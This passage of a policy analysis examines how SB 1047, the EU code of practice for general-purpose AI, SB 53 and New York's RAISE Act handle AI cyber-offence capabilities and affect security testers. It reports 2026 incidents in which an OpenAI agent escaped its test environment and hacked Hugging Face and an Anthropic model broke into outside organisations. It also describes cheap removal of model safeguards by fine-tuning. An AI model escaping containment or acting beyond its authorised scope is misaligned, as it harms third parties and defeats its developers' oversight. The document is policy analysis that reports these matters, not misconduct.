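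A security company that built such a product would usually have had no duties of its own. Fine-tuning a covered model would have made it a "developer" only if it spent more than $10 million and passed a computing threshold. But the bill treated a copy of a covered model combined with other software as a "derivative", and it required the original developer to take reasonable care over derivatives too. A small testing firm would therefore still have depended on how much risk the model's developer was willing to accept.

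### Who took part

The Senate Judiciary Committee listed nine opponents in April, all business associations. By 18 June the Assembly committee listed 19, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the technology groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress, and groups with little connection to frontier AI, such as the California Land Title Association. BSA, which represents software companies, opposed the bill unless it was amended, and EFF and Oakland Privacy offered to support it if it was.

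Neither register lists a security testing firm or bug bounty platform as a supporter or opponent. HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, which had both written to NIST about AI testing in February, are absent. The trade associations may have included security vendors, but the arguments the committees quoted from them were about vague duties, compliance costs and liability for other people's misuse.

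The register does not show which amendments EFF wanted, and the Assembly committee quoted nothing from the group. EFF may have had a security objection, given its record on export controls and the Georgia bill, but it also works on privacy, free expression and many other issues.

A June register also leaves out opponents who joined later, when the dispute peaked. In early August, CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, announced new opposition from AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California, and from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. More than 140 technology companies signed a letter organised by the startup investor Y Combinator, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill.

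Developers had more visible influence on the August amendments than security researchers did. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* credited Anthropic with many of them. One amendment replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", a change Wiener said he had made partly at Anthropic's request. That does not establish who proposed the "precise instructions" wording.

The June version of the bill called for a five-member Board of Frontier Models with no seat for a security expert. The August version expanded the board to nine members and required one to be an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

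### What security practitioners said

Dane Grace, a technical solutions manager at the cyber risk company Brinqa, told SC Media, a security trade publication, that the bill was "a complete piece of theater". He thought it would penalise small companies, discourage ethical newcomers who build open models and leave unclear who would judge "reasonable care". He made the same complaints as investors and did not mention penetration testing.

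The Effective Altruism Forum post *A major flaw in SP1047 re APTs and sophisticated threat* drew more directly on security work. It addressed the developer's duty to protect its model from theft and tampering, including by the well-funded, patient intruders known as advanced persistent threats. The post argued that no defence keeps such intruders out forever, that the outside auditor required by the bill would give them another way in, and that security vendors would go on disclaiming liability in their contracts. A commenter replied that the bill required appropriate protections rather than perfect ones, and the final text did ask only for "reasonable" measures. The dispute was about securing the model and did not concern who could use one for research.

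Not everyone in the security trade was hostile to the bill. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, described it in *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* as creating safeguards for critical infrastructure against attacks that use AI.

The objection closest to a researchers' argument came from an investor, Chris Lengerich. In Context Fund's *Alternative to SB 1047*, a letter of 29 April, he urged Wiener to scrap the text and enact a safe harbour for independent evaluation of AI. He wrote that security researchers needed access to data and legal protection against losing their accounts with AI providers. Like HackerOne's later safe harbour, his proposal was for people who test AI systems, although an account ban would hurt a penetration tester just as much.

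Several opponents warned of a "chilling effect", a phrase security researchers had long used about hacking laws. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* applied it to AI research and development in general. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, used it to mean that developers would hold back because of vague terms and the threat of perjury charges, which the August amendments later removed. Neither gave the example of a researcher who stops looking for software flaws.

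### Dual use and open models

The arguments about dual use were closer to the researchers' concerns. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, a personal submission, Jeremy Howard (2024), the head of the AI lab Answer.AI, compared a model to a word processor, a calculator and a web browser. He argued that the maker of a general-purpose tool cannot ensure that nobody misuses it, and that if the law makes the maker liable, only large companies with legal departments will build such tools. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) similarly pointed out that the developer of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will write a ransom note with it.

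The comparison to a word processor is weaker for hacking than for ransom notes. A model that finds flaws and writes exploits gives its user a skill he may not have, which a word processor does not do for an extortionist. Penetration testing tools, which companies sell lawfully even though criminals also use them, would have been a closer match. The export control dispute had already produced a long argument about how to regulate these tools, but neither letter drew on it.

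In June, Howard (2024) made a more specific argument about open-weight models. *What policy makers need to know about AI* distinguishes releasing a model, meaning its parameters and code, from deploying it in a working system. A company can filter requests and watch for abuse when it deploys a model, but it can do neither with copies it has released, which users can quickly retrain. Howard described a version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 that gave entirely different answers on Taiwan and the detention of Uyghurs after other developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03 per cent of the original training time. The example shows how easily users can remove a model's trained restraint, but not that brief training would give a model hacking skills it lacked.

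The Assembly committee shared part of this concern. Its analysis cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after others had fine-tuned it on a much larger scale. It proposed letting a state body adjust the threshold at which responsibility passed from the original developer to those who fine-tuned the model.

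SB 1047 would have given a cautious developer a reason not to release the parameters of a model that was good at writing exploits. The developer could add safeguards before release, but users could strip them out. According to Brookings, doing so for the open models of 2024 took less than $2.50 and 45 minutes' work. If someone then used the model in a catastrophic attack, a jury might find that releasing it had been careless. But if the developer kept the model on its own servers, defenders could not run it on theirs, where they can examine a client's confidential data without a provider's refusals. Hugging Face's responders relied on being able to do this in July 2026, but the company did not make this argument in its 2024 letter.

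Howard touched on it only briefly. He warned that closing off large models would stop the community from using them "to improve defense against bad actors", and that outside experts need access to a model's parameters to study its security. He did not describe flaw-finding or penetration testing. He proposed regulating deployment but not release, which would have suited testers because the law could then take into account what a particular user did with the model and whether she had permission. It would have done less about a criminal running a downloaded model in private, who is already breaking the law and has no provider watching him.

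*Blenders Versus Bombs*, an essay against the bill, made the same distinction between models and uses. It argued that an electric motor can go into many devices, so nobody can judge a blender's safety by examining the motor alone. On this view, an authorised test and a break-in are separate applications of one model, though the essay was about AI in general and did not discuss that example.

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill was unnecessary because federal law already punished large cyberattacks. It cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which independent researchers had spent years trying to soften. The firm also warned that hackers could exploit the shutdown mechanism the bill required, as they might exploit a backdoor in encryption. The Assembly committee had tried to address that kind of objection in June by redefining "full shutdown" so that a developer could build the switch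 into its hardware without changing the model.

### The supporters' replies

Wiener and his allies mostly answered the objections about cost, startups and open models. The Assembly committee called the requirements "not onerous" because they resembled procedures that developers already claimed to follow and applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It said the ban on release addressed extreme cases involving unreasonable risks of mass casualties or massive economic damage. On that reading, the bill was far from targeting everyday vulnerability research.

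In an open letter to AI developers, which Howard quoted, Wiener acknowledged that testing would focus on capabilities. Developers of very large open models would have to test for "a handful of extremely hazardous capabilities" and, if they found one, install reasonable safeguards against mass harm. Howard replied that a developer can put safeguards into a system but not into a released model. The later change to "reasonable care" reduced this difficulty but did not remove it. Brookings accepted that the bill would make some open releases harder, but only to the extent that ordinary negligence law did not already do so.

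Supporters also pointed out that the leading companies had promised similar testing before the bill existed. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to test their systems for dangers including cybersecurity risks, with some help from outside experts, and to make it easier for third parties to find and report vulnerabilities. *Setting the Record Straight*, a response to critical House Democrats, used these commitments to argue that the bill's tests were feasible. The commitments also weaken any claim that SB 1047 would have been the sole cause of a refusal, since the companies had their own reasons to look for hacking ability, although a legal duty would have made it harder for them to change their minds.

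OpenAI argued that Congress, rather than a state, should deal with risks to national security. In August, Wiener responded with a press release that cited endorsements from senior defence officials, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Their support strengthened the case that a state could legislate on such risks, but it did not address how the bill might affect professional penetration testers.

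### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to *California's AI Act Vetoed* in Communications of the ACM, he worried about harm to California's AI industry, wanted rules based on evidence and doubted that a model's size or training cost was the right measure of danger. He suggested that it might be better to look at where companies deploy a system or whether it uses sensitive data. None of the reasons in the article concerns vulnerability research, penetration testing or defensive tools.

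A rule based on deployment could in principle separate an authorised test from a break-in, but Newsom did not make that argument. He also warned that smaller models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. Applied to hacking, that objection works against security researchers, because it is a reason to regulate more of the models they use for testing. He then appointed experts to advise on what should come next, including two of the bill's academic critics, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley.

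## The EU code of practice, November 2024 to 2026: cyber offence and the comments on it

The European Commission released the first draft of its code of practice for general-purpose AI on 14 November 2024 (*European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*, by the law firm A&O Shearman), less than seven weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The code, which is voluntary to sign, sets out one way for developers to meet their mandatory duties under the EU's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts, appointed by the Commission as chairs and vice-chairs, wrote three drafts and a final text in about nine months.

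The part of the code that deals with hacking, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk in any model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, a tenth of the figure in SB 1047. In a statement published with the final text, the experts wrote that they had assumed 5 to 15 companies would be covered, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. The chapter applies to models rather than the products that other companies build on them, so a security vendor that adds a frontier model to its scanner would not normally have duties of its own.

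### How the cyber wording changed

The first draft told developers to treat "cyber offence" as a systemic risk and defined it as risks from offensive capabilities "such as vulnerability discovery or exploitation". The definition had no minimum scale and did not mention malicious users. A model that found the missing size check in the picture-upload program would have had one of the listed capabilities, even if its only user was the researcher who reported the flaw. The draft acknowledged that many dangerous capabilities were also important for beneficial uses.

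| | The cyber risk | Skills named | Beneficial uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Offensive cyber capabilities of any scale | Vulnerability discovery or exploitation, as examples | Many dangerous capabilities also have them |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Capabilities that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation and attack scaling, as examples | As before, and a capability alone does not prove systemic risk |
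| Third draft, March 2025 | As in the second draft | The same three plus "operational use", no longer as examples | The same statement, but only as possible material for a recital |
| Final text, July 2025 | Enabling such attacks, including by lowering barriers for malicious actors or increasing an operation's impact | The same four, as examples of how this could happen | A recital favours precise methods that preserve beneficial capabilities |

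The change most useful to defenders came early, in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024). The draft limited the cyber risk to "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", which clearly excluded an ordinary penetration test. It also explained that capabilities are not risks in themselves. But its entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a note that it was "without prejudice to legitimate scientific research", and the cyber entry had no such note. A vulnerability researcher who thought a developer was being too cautious therefore couldn't point to a sentence in the code for support, as a vaccine researcher could.

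The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025), was worse for defenders in one way and better in another. The experts removed the words "for example" before the list of skills, and a new glossary defined "including" as introducing the minimum that a term required. Automated vulnerability discovery, previously an illustration of the risk, therefore became a compulsory part of it. But the glossary also defined a cyberattack as "an unauthorised action against computer infrastructure" that compromised its contents. A penetration test within a signed scope would have fallen outside this definition because it is authorised.

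That definition listed the "discovery and exploitation of cyber-vulnerabilities" among its examples of unauthorised actions, although someone who finds a flaw in software on her own laptop has not acted against anybody else's infrastructure. But it did make authorisation part of the meaning of a cyberattack, a term SB 1047 had left undefined. The final glossary has no entry for the term.

In July 2025 the experts made the four skills examples again and emphasised what attackers gain. The risk now includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact of offensive operations. A developer can argue that a model does neither if it finds only the flaws that existing scanners find. The wording resembles that of SB 1047 in March 2024 and has the same weakness, because a developer cannot make this argument for a model that finds flaws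 defenders' current tools miss.

### From expected harm to capability

The experts narrowed the definition of the risk and tied the developer's duties more closely to what a model can do. Each developer must divide a risk into tiers and decide what safeguards each tier requires. Under the second draft, a company could define its tiers by capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or how people used the model. The final text requires measurable tiers based on capabilities, although a company may add other measures. For cyber offence, a company must use tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached.

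In the third draft, the experts asked developers to forecast only when their models would gain particular capabilities, because commenters had told them that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict. The Future of Life Institute had made much the same point about the $500 million minimum in SB 1047. This reasoning may explain why the code, like the Californian bill, has developers measure skills that defenders also use.

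A developer can set its tiers high. The third draft included a sample tier for a model that could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state agency, for no more than human experts would cost. The experts drafting the code offered it only to illustrate the format and did not endorse its content. The safeguard they attached to it was to protect the model from theft, to a standard that nobody could yet meet. A company that followed the example would have focused on guarding the model's parameters, which might have made no difference to penetration testers.

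### What the commenters asked for

HackerOne, the Center for Democracy & Technology's European office, Hugging Face and the security chief of a software vendor all commented publicly on the code, but none argued that the cyber category would hamper vulnerability research or penetration testing. These four are a small sample. According to the third draft's opening statement, the experts counted 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

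HackerOne's *Public Policy* page lists its comments on the second draft as filed on 15 January 2025, the deadline. Booth and Woolslayer later explained on the company's behalf, in *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, that it had asked for red teaming, vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties. The final text included most of what HackerOne wanted, and Ilona Cohen welcomed its "frequent active red-teaming", secure channels for outsiders to report security issues, competitive bug bounties and protection for internal whistleblowers, in a statement quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *EU's Draft AI Code Draws HackerOne's Praise for Red-Teaming and Bug Bounties* (2025).

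Those measures help security researchers who test AI companies, the same group that HackerOne's safe harbour of January 2026 would cover. The final text puts the bounties, reporting channels and frequent red teaming in an appendix on protecting the developer's own network and unreleased models from intruders. HackerOne sells several of these services, and Booth and Woolslayer ended by inviting companies to get in touch. They did not discuss the cyber offence category or what a developer might refuse to do for a tester working on a client's systems.

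CDT Europe, the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy & Technology, did challenge the category, but for a different reason. In its comments on the first draft, it complained that cyber offence and weapons of mass destruction came at the top of the list despite "a lack of clear evidence" that current or imminent models added much to the danger from existing technology. It argued that developers would devote limited resources to the risks the code named, at the expense of better-documented harms. It wanted a broader entry on discrimination and new entries on privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. It also asked the experts to put the least speculative risks first or state that the order had no significance.

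The experts rejected CDT Europe's main point. In the third draft they removed discrimination from the compulsory list, explaining that other laws dealt better with some of the risks they had dropped. If they had agreed with CDT Europe, developers might have felt less pressure over hacking. CDT Europe's view of the evidence on cyberattacks is now out of date, because in the summer of 2026 AI agents broke into outside organisations without anyone telling them to.

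CDT Europe's comments on free expression have held up better. It observed that the analysis behind a vaccine can be hard to tell from the analysis behind a biological weapon. It asked that every decision on safeguards consider the effect on a model's performance and protect beneficial uses as far as possible. It gave no example from security testing, but such a rule would have helped testers more than anything HackerOne is known to have requested. CDT Europe also preferred safeguards that look at users' behaviour to those that judge content. Those would help penetration testers less, because their behaviour during a job closely resembles an intruder's.

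Hugging Face made the comment closest to the dual-use objection. *EU AI Act* (2024), its December 2024 summary of its comments on the first draft, criticised the risk list for favouring remote hazards that a few large developers had already chosen to study. The company argued that smaller companies would struggle to share solutions to problems on which scientists had reached no consensus. It considered cyber offence better grounded than most of the listed risks, but doubted that anyone could connect it to measurable features of a model "outside of a specific deployment context". On that view, a model's score on an exploit-writing test is little help in judging risk without knowing who will use the model and against which systems.

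As a remedy, Hugging Face proposed benchmarks that would measure a model's performance on intended and hostile uses together, so that developers could see the trade-off. For hacking, a developer might give the same set of flawed programs to two versions of a model, one with safeguards and one without. It would then record how many flaws each version helped a maintainer fix and how many it helped an attacker exploit. If the safeguards halved both numbers, they would hinder attackers but also greatly reduce the model's usefulness to defenders.

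The final code requires roughly half of that comparison. Developers must report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. They do not have to report how much useful work the safeguards prevent.

Randolph Barr, chief information security officer at the software vendor Cequence Security, told Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that the experts had taken input from "just a handful of large companies" and had largely excluded smaller ones. He feared that the resulting standards would suit the incumbents' appetite for risk. His description of the consultation is wrong, because it had nearly 1,000 participants and the experts invited written comments on each draft. He might have had a better case that large companies had too much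 influence, since Hugging Face, which took part, also thought that the largest developers had shaped the list. Neither complaint was about security research, and Barr praised the code's references to adversarial testing.

### What the final code offers defenders

The code gives a developer some room to judge severity in context. The developer must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, taking into account the software around the model, how it will release the model and how vulnerable the likely targets are. It must also consider the "offence-defence balance", a security term for whether a new tool helps attackers more than defenders. A developer could therefore argue that its model lets maintainers patch flaws faster than criminals can exploit them. But the code spells out only the attackers' side of the balance, listing the number, capability and motivation of malicious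 actors.

The code has no step for weighing benefits against risks. A developer uses its own criteria, with a safety margin, to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, and may go ahead only if it is. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the release or withhold the model. Helping many hospitals find their security flaws sooner would therefore not make an unacceptable risk acceptable.

Two passages soften this a little. One recital, which uses biomedical research as its example, encourages "targeted methods that specifically address risks while maintaining beneficial capabilities" and notes that such precision takes more effort. The glossary defines "appropriate" safeguards as those suitable and necessary for dealing with systemic risk. A tester could argue that a filter which refuses to explain a routine scan report is not necessary for preventing a large-scale attack, but she has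 no procedure for putting that argument to the developer. Another recital, on the precautionary principle, also supports caution where the science is incomplete.

The code's examples of safeguards matter more to her daily work. They include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, limiting access to vetted users and holding back the parameters at first. The code does not require any particular safeguard, but its examples tie a frontier AI rule more directly to the refusals researchers complain about than anything in SB 1047 did. That bill left the choice of safeguards to the developer and did not list refusals or vetting.

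Safeguards also have to withstand attempts to get around them. If a model helps anyone who claims to have a client's permission, attackers will make the same claim, so a developer that takes this requirement seriously will tend to verify its users or refuse the request. Developers may also watch software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use their models. This monitoring could draw attention to a researcher who publishes a proof of concept, although the code of practice does not treat publication as misuse.

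### Protection for external evaluators

The code gives its strongest protection to people who examine the models themselves. Companies that sign must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The companies may not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing the models or publishing what they find. Technical retaliation presumably includes closing an evaluator's account, which neither the American copyright exemption nor the Justice Department's charging policy prevents.

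Evaluators keep the protection as long as they:

- do not deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
- do not deliberately access or use confidential user data unlawfully, and handle any they come across with care;
- do not deliberately endanger the public in a serious way with the access they have been given;
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the company's disclosure procedure, under which it can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days.

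The company chooses its evaluators by its own published criteria, and they must be financially and operationally independent of it. It can skip giving them this access if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already gone through the process. For the separate evaluations before release, it must look for outsiders with expertise in the risk concerned, so experienced penetration testers who have also learned to evaluate models could be hired for these.

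To measure the model's hacking ability, such an evaluator may well use it to attack a practice network. She loses the protection if she uses the model on a client's payroll server, and the code then does not require the developer to give her access or keep her account open. SB 1047's exemption for evaluation had nearly the same limit. The code's promise also binds only the companies that sign it, so it does not stop a third party from suing an evaluator or a prosecutor from charging her under a national hacking law.

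### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It has to wait another year for models that were on the market before the rules began to apply in August 2025.

The AI Office's first known use of its power to request information concerned break-ins by AI agents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed in October that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how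 models are used", according to *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Some argue that its research exemption covers what happens in a developer's own tests, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The code suggests otherwise, since companies that sign it agree to manage risks during development as well as after release. Even if this reading of the exemption is right, it would protect developers that test unreleased models but not testers who use released ones. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Formal investigations could begin that month, with fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales.

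Both companies' incidents began in their own testing, so they are poor evidence about outside researchers. The Commission's findings could still affect defenders. If it decides the companies monitored use too loosely, the companies may watch and restrict security work more closely. If it finds too little external evaluation, more outsiders may get protected access to the models.

Neither result would help defenders who are blocked by a provider's safeguards, as Hugging Face's responders were in July. Virkkunen did not list defenders' access among the subjects of the requests. The Commission would also have little basis in the code for objecting, because a provider can satisfy the rules on acceptable risk without counting the defensive work it blocks.

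## SB 53 and the RAISE Act in 2025: from capability to unsupervised conduct

Senator Wiener based his second bill, SB 53, partly on a June 2025 report by experts whom Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047. The bill required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a written account of how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Unlike SB 1047, it did not forbid them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

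Between July and September 2025, California legislators changed SB 53 from covering models that could help someone with a cyberattack to covering models that might carry one out without human supervision. New York's legislators started from different wording in the RAISE Act but ended up with the same phrase as SB 53.

### "Dangerous capability" in the July draft

The July draft of SB 53 used the term "dangerous capability" to define catastrophic risk, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July. A risk was catastrophic if an incident involving such a capability could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The draft listed four of these capabilities, including the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack".

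"Assist" is broader than the "precise instructions" SB 1047 had ended up requiring, because a model can assist an intruder merely by pointing out the missing size check in the picture-upload program. A model that can point it out to the program's maker can also point it out to an intruder, so almost any model useful for vulnerability research would have had the capability. The draft's entry for theft, extortion and serious or violent felonies applied only if the model acted "with limited human intervention", but the cyberattack entry had no such condition.

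The committee then proposed amendments that gave capability more weight. Developers would have to set capability thresholds, disclose when a model exceeded one, and document their response.

### The September definition

On 5 September legislators dropped the separate term and moved its contents into the definition of catastrophic risk. The committee's second analysis, also called *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, listed this among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. The harm threshold for deaths and serious injuries fell from more than 100 to more than 50, and all the harm now had to come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

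- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The cyberattack provision does not cover a penetration tester who directs a model, because she supervises it. She chooses the target, reads the model's suggestions and decides whether to run an exploit. The harm threshold already excluded ordinary tests, but her supervision would exclude even a test that went wrong and crashed a hospital's systems.

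The same words exclude many attacks. Suppose a criminal asks a model for ransomware, checks the code and sends it to a thousand companies himself. The model has not acted unsupervised, so the cyberattack entry does not apply, however much damage follows. Legislators kept helping humans in the weapons entry but removed it from the cyberattack entry. The wording therefore separates supervised from unsupervised hacking, and either kind can be an attack or an authorised test. A tester who leaves an agent to scan a client's network overnight may not benefit from this distinction, and critics raised the same problem with the state laws of 2026.

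The definition's exclusions help testers only a little. A developer need not count risks from information that the public can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model. SB 1047's similar exclusion covered only information that an ordinary person could reasonably find. SB 53 has no such test, so its exclusion also covers material that only specialists would find or understand, such as a conference talk on exploiting memory errors, but it does not cover unpublished flaws.

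Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. It would protect a federal agency's hacking team, but not a hospital that lawfully tests its network or the testers it hires. Legislators could have added a few words to extend the exclusion to authorised testing.

### Capability thresholds in the safety framework

Although the definition now depends on conduct, developers still have to measure capability. Each large developer must describe in its framework how it sets and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and how it applies safeguards based on the results. For cyberattacks, this means testing for the hacking skills that penetration testers use every day.

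The committee wrote that each kind of conduct listed in the September definition "represents a capability" that used to require expert knowledge. Launching a large cyberattack once took a skilled computer scientist, but a frontier model can write malware and "autonomously identify backdoors and other exploitable vulnerabilities".

Defenders also want that ability. A maintainer with a million lines of old code and no security staff would welcome a model that searched the code unprompted and listed the exploitable flaws. The committee had good reason to worry, since an attacker with the same list could exploit the flaws before the maintainer patched them. But its passages on cyberattack do not mention defensive uses, and the law does not require developers to consider what defenders lose when a model refuses to help.

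The legal pressure on developers is weaker than it would have been under SB 1047. SB 53 sets no thresholds and prescribes no safeguards. Gluck (2026) noted in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any particular test. But California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, so the framework's wording matters. A developer that has promised that every model above its hacking threshold will refuse to write exploits would break that promise by making an exception for a tester. It could make the exception and still comply if its framework promised fuller access for vetted testers.

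A developer may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Security researchers might therefore achieve more by persuading a few developers to write authorised testing into their frameworks than by asking legislators to amend the statute.

SB 53 does give researchers some information. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. A testing firm can therefore check the restrictions before it builds a service on the model, and complain about them, although the developer has no duty to change them. The developer may redact its documents to protect public safety or its own cybersecurity, and its hacking thresholds are an obvious candidate because attackers would learn from them what the model can do.

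Supporters of SB 53 said that developers had already adopted or promised these practices. A California State Senate press release from Wiener's office said the bill codified voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the committee that it would formalise what many frontier developers already did, and argued that without a law, competition might tempt developers to "dial back" their safety programmes. As with SB 1047, the promises came before the bill, so the law is a poor explanation for why models first refused requests. It may help explain why a developer keeps a restriction when its rivals loosen theirs.

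### How New York's wording came to match

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, before SB 53 had its final wording. The passed text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), did not contain the word "cyberattack". It covered harm from a model that acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and whose conduct, if committed by a human, would have been a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. An earlier Senate print had covered models that acted with "limited human intervention". The change helped testers, because a person who approves a few important steps in a test provides limited but still meaningful intervention.

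The June text may also have had an advantage for authorised testing. It did not mention penetration testing, but it relied on criminal law, and hacking offences usually depend on a lack of authorisation. A penetration test that stayed within the scope the system's owner had signed would therefore probably not have been a crime, even if a model had run the whole test alone.

But the June bill was harsher on developers. It banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An earlier edition of *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2025) listed the ban first among the differences between the two states' texts. Developers would also have had to report "unauthorized use of a frontier model" if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical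 harm. That requirement could have encouraged them to watch more closely for people violating the terms of service.

Another clause limited a developer's responsibility for harm caused by other people. The developer would be responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated that conduct. Under the earlier print, making the harm substantially easier or more likely would have been enough. The June wording gave a developer a better defence if it had helped a legitimate tester whose exploit was later stolen by a criminal.

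Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed and replaced the June text. The new text has the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, including the words about a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and the same duty to set capability thresholds.

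| | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber wording | Capacity to conduct or assist in a cyberattack | Cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | No separate cyber entry; a crime with no meaningful human intervention | Same as SB 53 as signed |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
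| Damage | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | No | Yes | No |

New York's act no longer ties hacking to criminal law, because the state adopted California's wording. Both laws now list "cyberattack" separately from the crimes of murder, assault, extortion and theft, and neither defines it. A court might decide that an authorised test is not a cyberattack, but a developer setting its thresholds has no text to rely on. New York's amended act also dropped the three-part limit on responsibility for other people's conduct, though a developer may still argue that someone else caused the harm.

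In exchange, lawmakers dropped the ban on release and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The hacking thresholds that developers set for themselves now matter more than any state decision that a model is too dangerous to release.

New York's regulators have more power than California's to clarify the law. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can make rules, and from 2028 its annual reports may recommend changes to the statute. Security researchers could ask the office to explain how authorised testing fits the definition of a cyberattack. California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature about which models and developers the law covers.

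### The university exemption

Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities. Under the June text, a university did not count as a large developer to the extent that it was doing academic research. The amended act limits the exemption to institutions in New York State and to "academic research regarding artificial intelligence models". It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state.

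This exemption does not help independent researchers or small testing firms, but they have little need of it. The act's duties apply only to those who train frontier models, not to a person who uses somebody else's model to examine a router. The exemption would matter to a university that trained its own very large model.

Academics who use commercial models for vulnerability research are hardly better off. If a professor at a New York university asks a model to find flaws in hospital software, she is using AI to study another system, which is not obviously research "regarding" AI models. Even if it were, the exemption would only free her university from a developer's duties. The company that supplies the model would still apply its framework to her requests, as it would to an unaffiliated researcher's.

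### Who took part in California and New York

The September committee analysis lists more than 50 supporters of SB 53, including AI safety groups, unions, children's charities and Anthropic. It lists nine opponents, all business associations, four of which would have dropped their opposition if legislators had amended the bill. No security testing company, bug bounty platform or security vendor appears on either side. EFF, which had offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it, is also missing. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists positions as of 9 September and names no security company either.

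The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued in a joint letter to the committee that the law should also cover risky models from small companies. This might have extended it to more of the models that security testers use. They also wanted the original developer not to be responsible for models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified. This could have helped security vendors that retrain models to find flaws, because the original developer would have had less reason to restrict what the vendors did with them. The groups did not make that argument, and their letter did not discuss penetration testing.

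In cybersecurity, the associations worried mainly about developers' own secrets. Developers have to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of risks from their internal use of models, and the associations feared that criminals or foreign governments might steal these summaries. They also quoted advice from Newsom's experts that people should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully, after warning those able to fix them. This advice was about flaws in AI models, though security researchers follow a similar practice when they report flaws.

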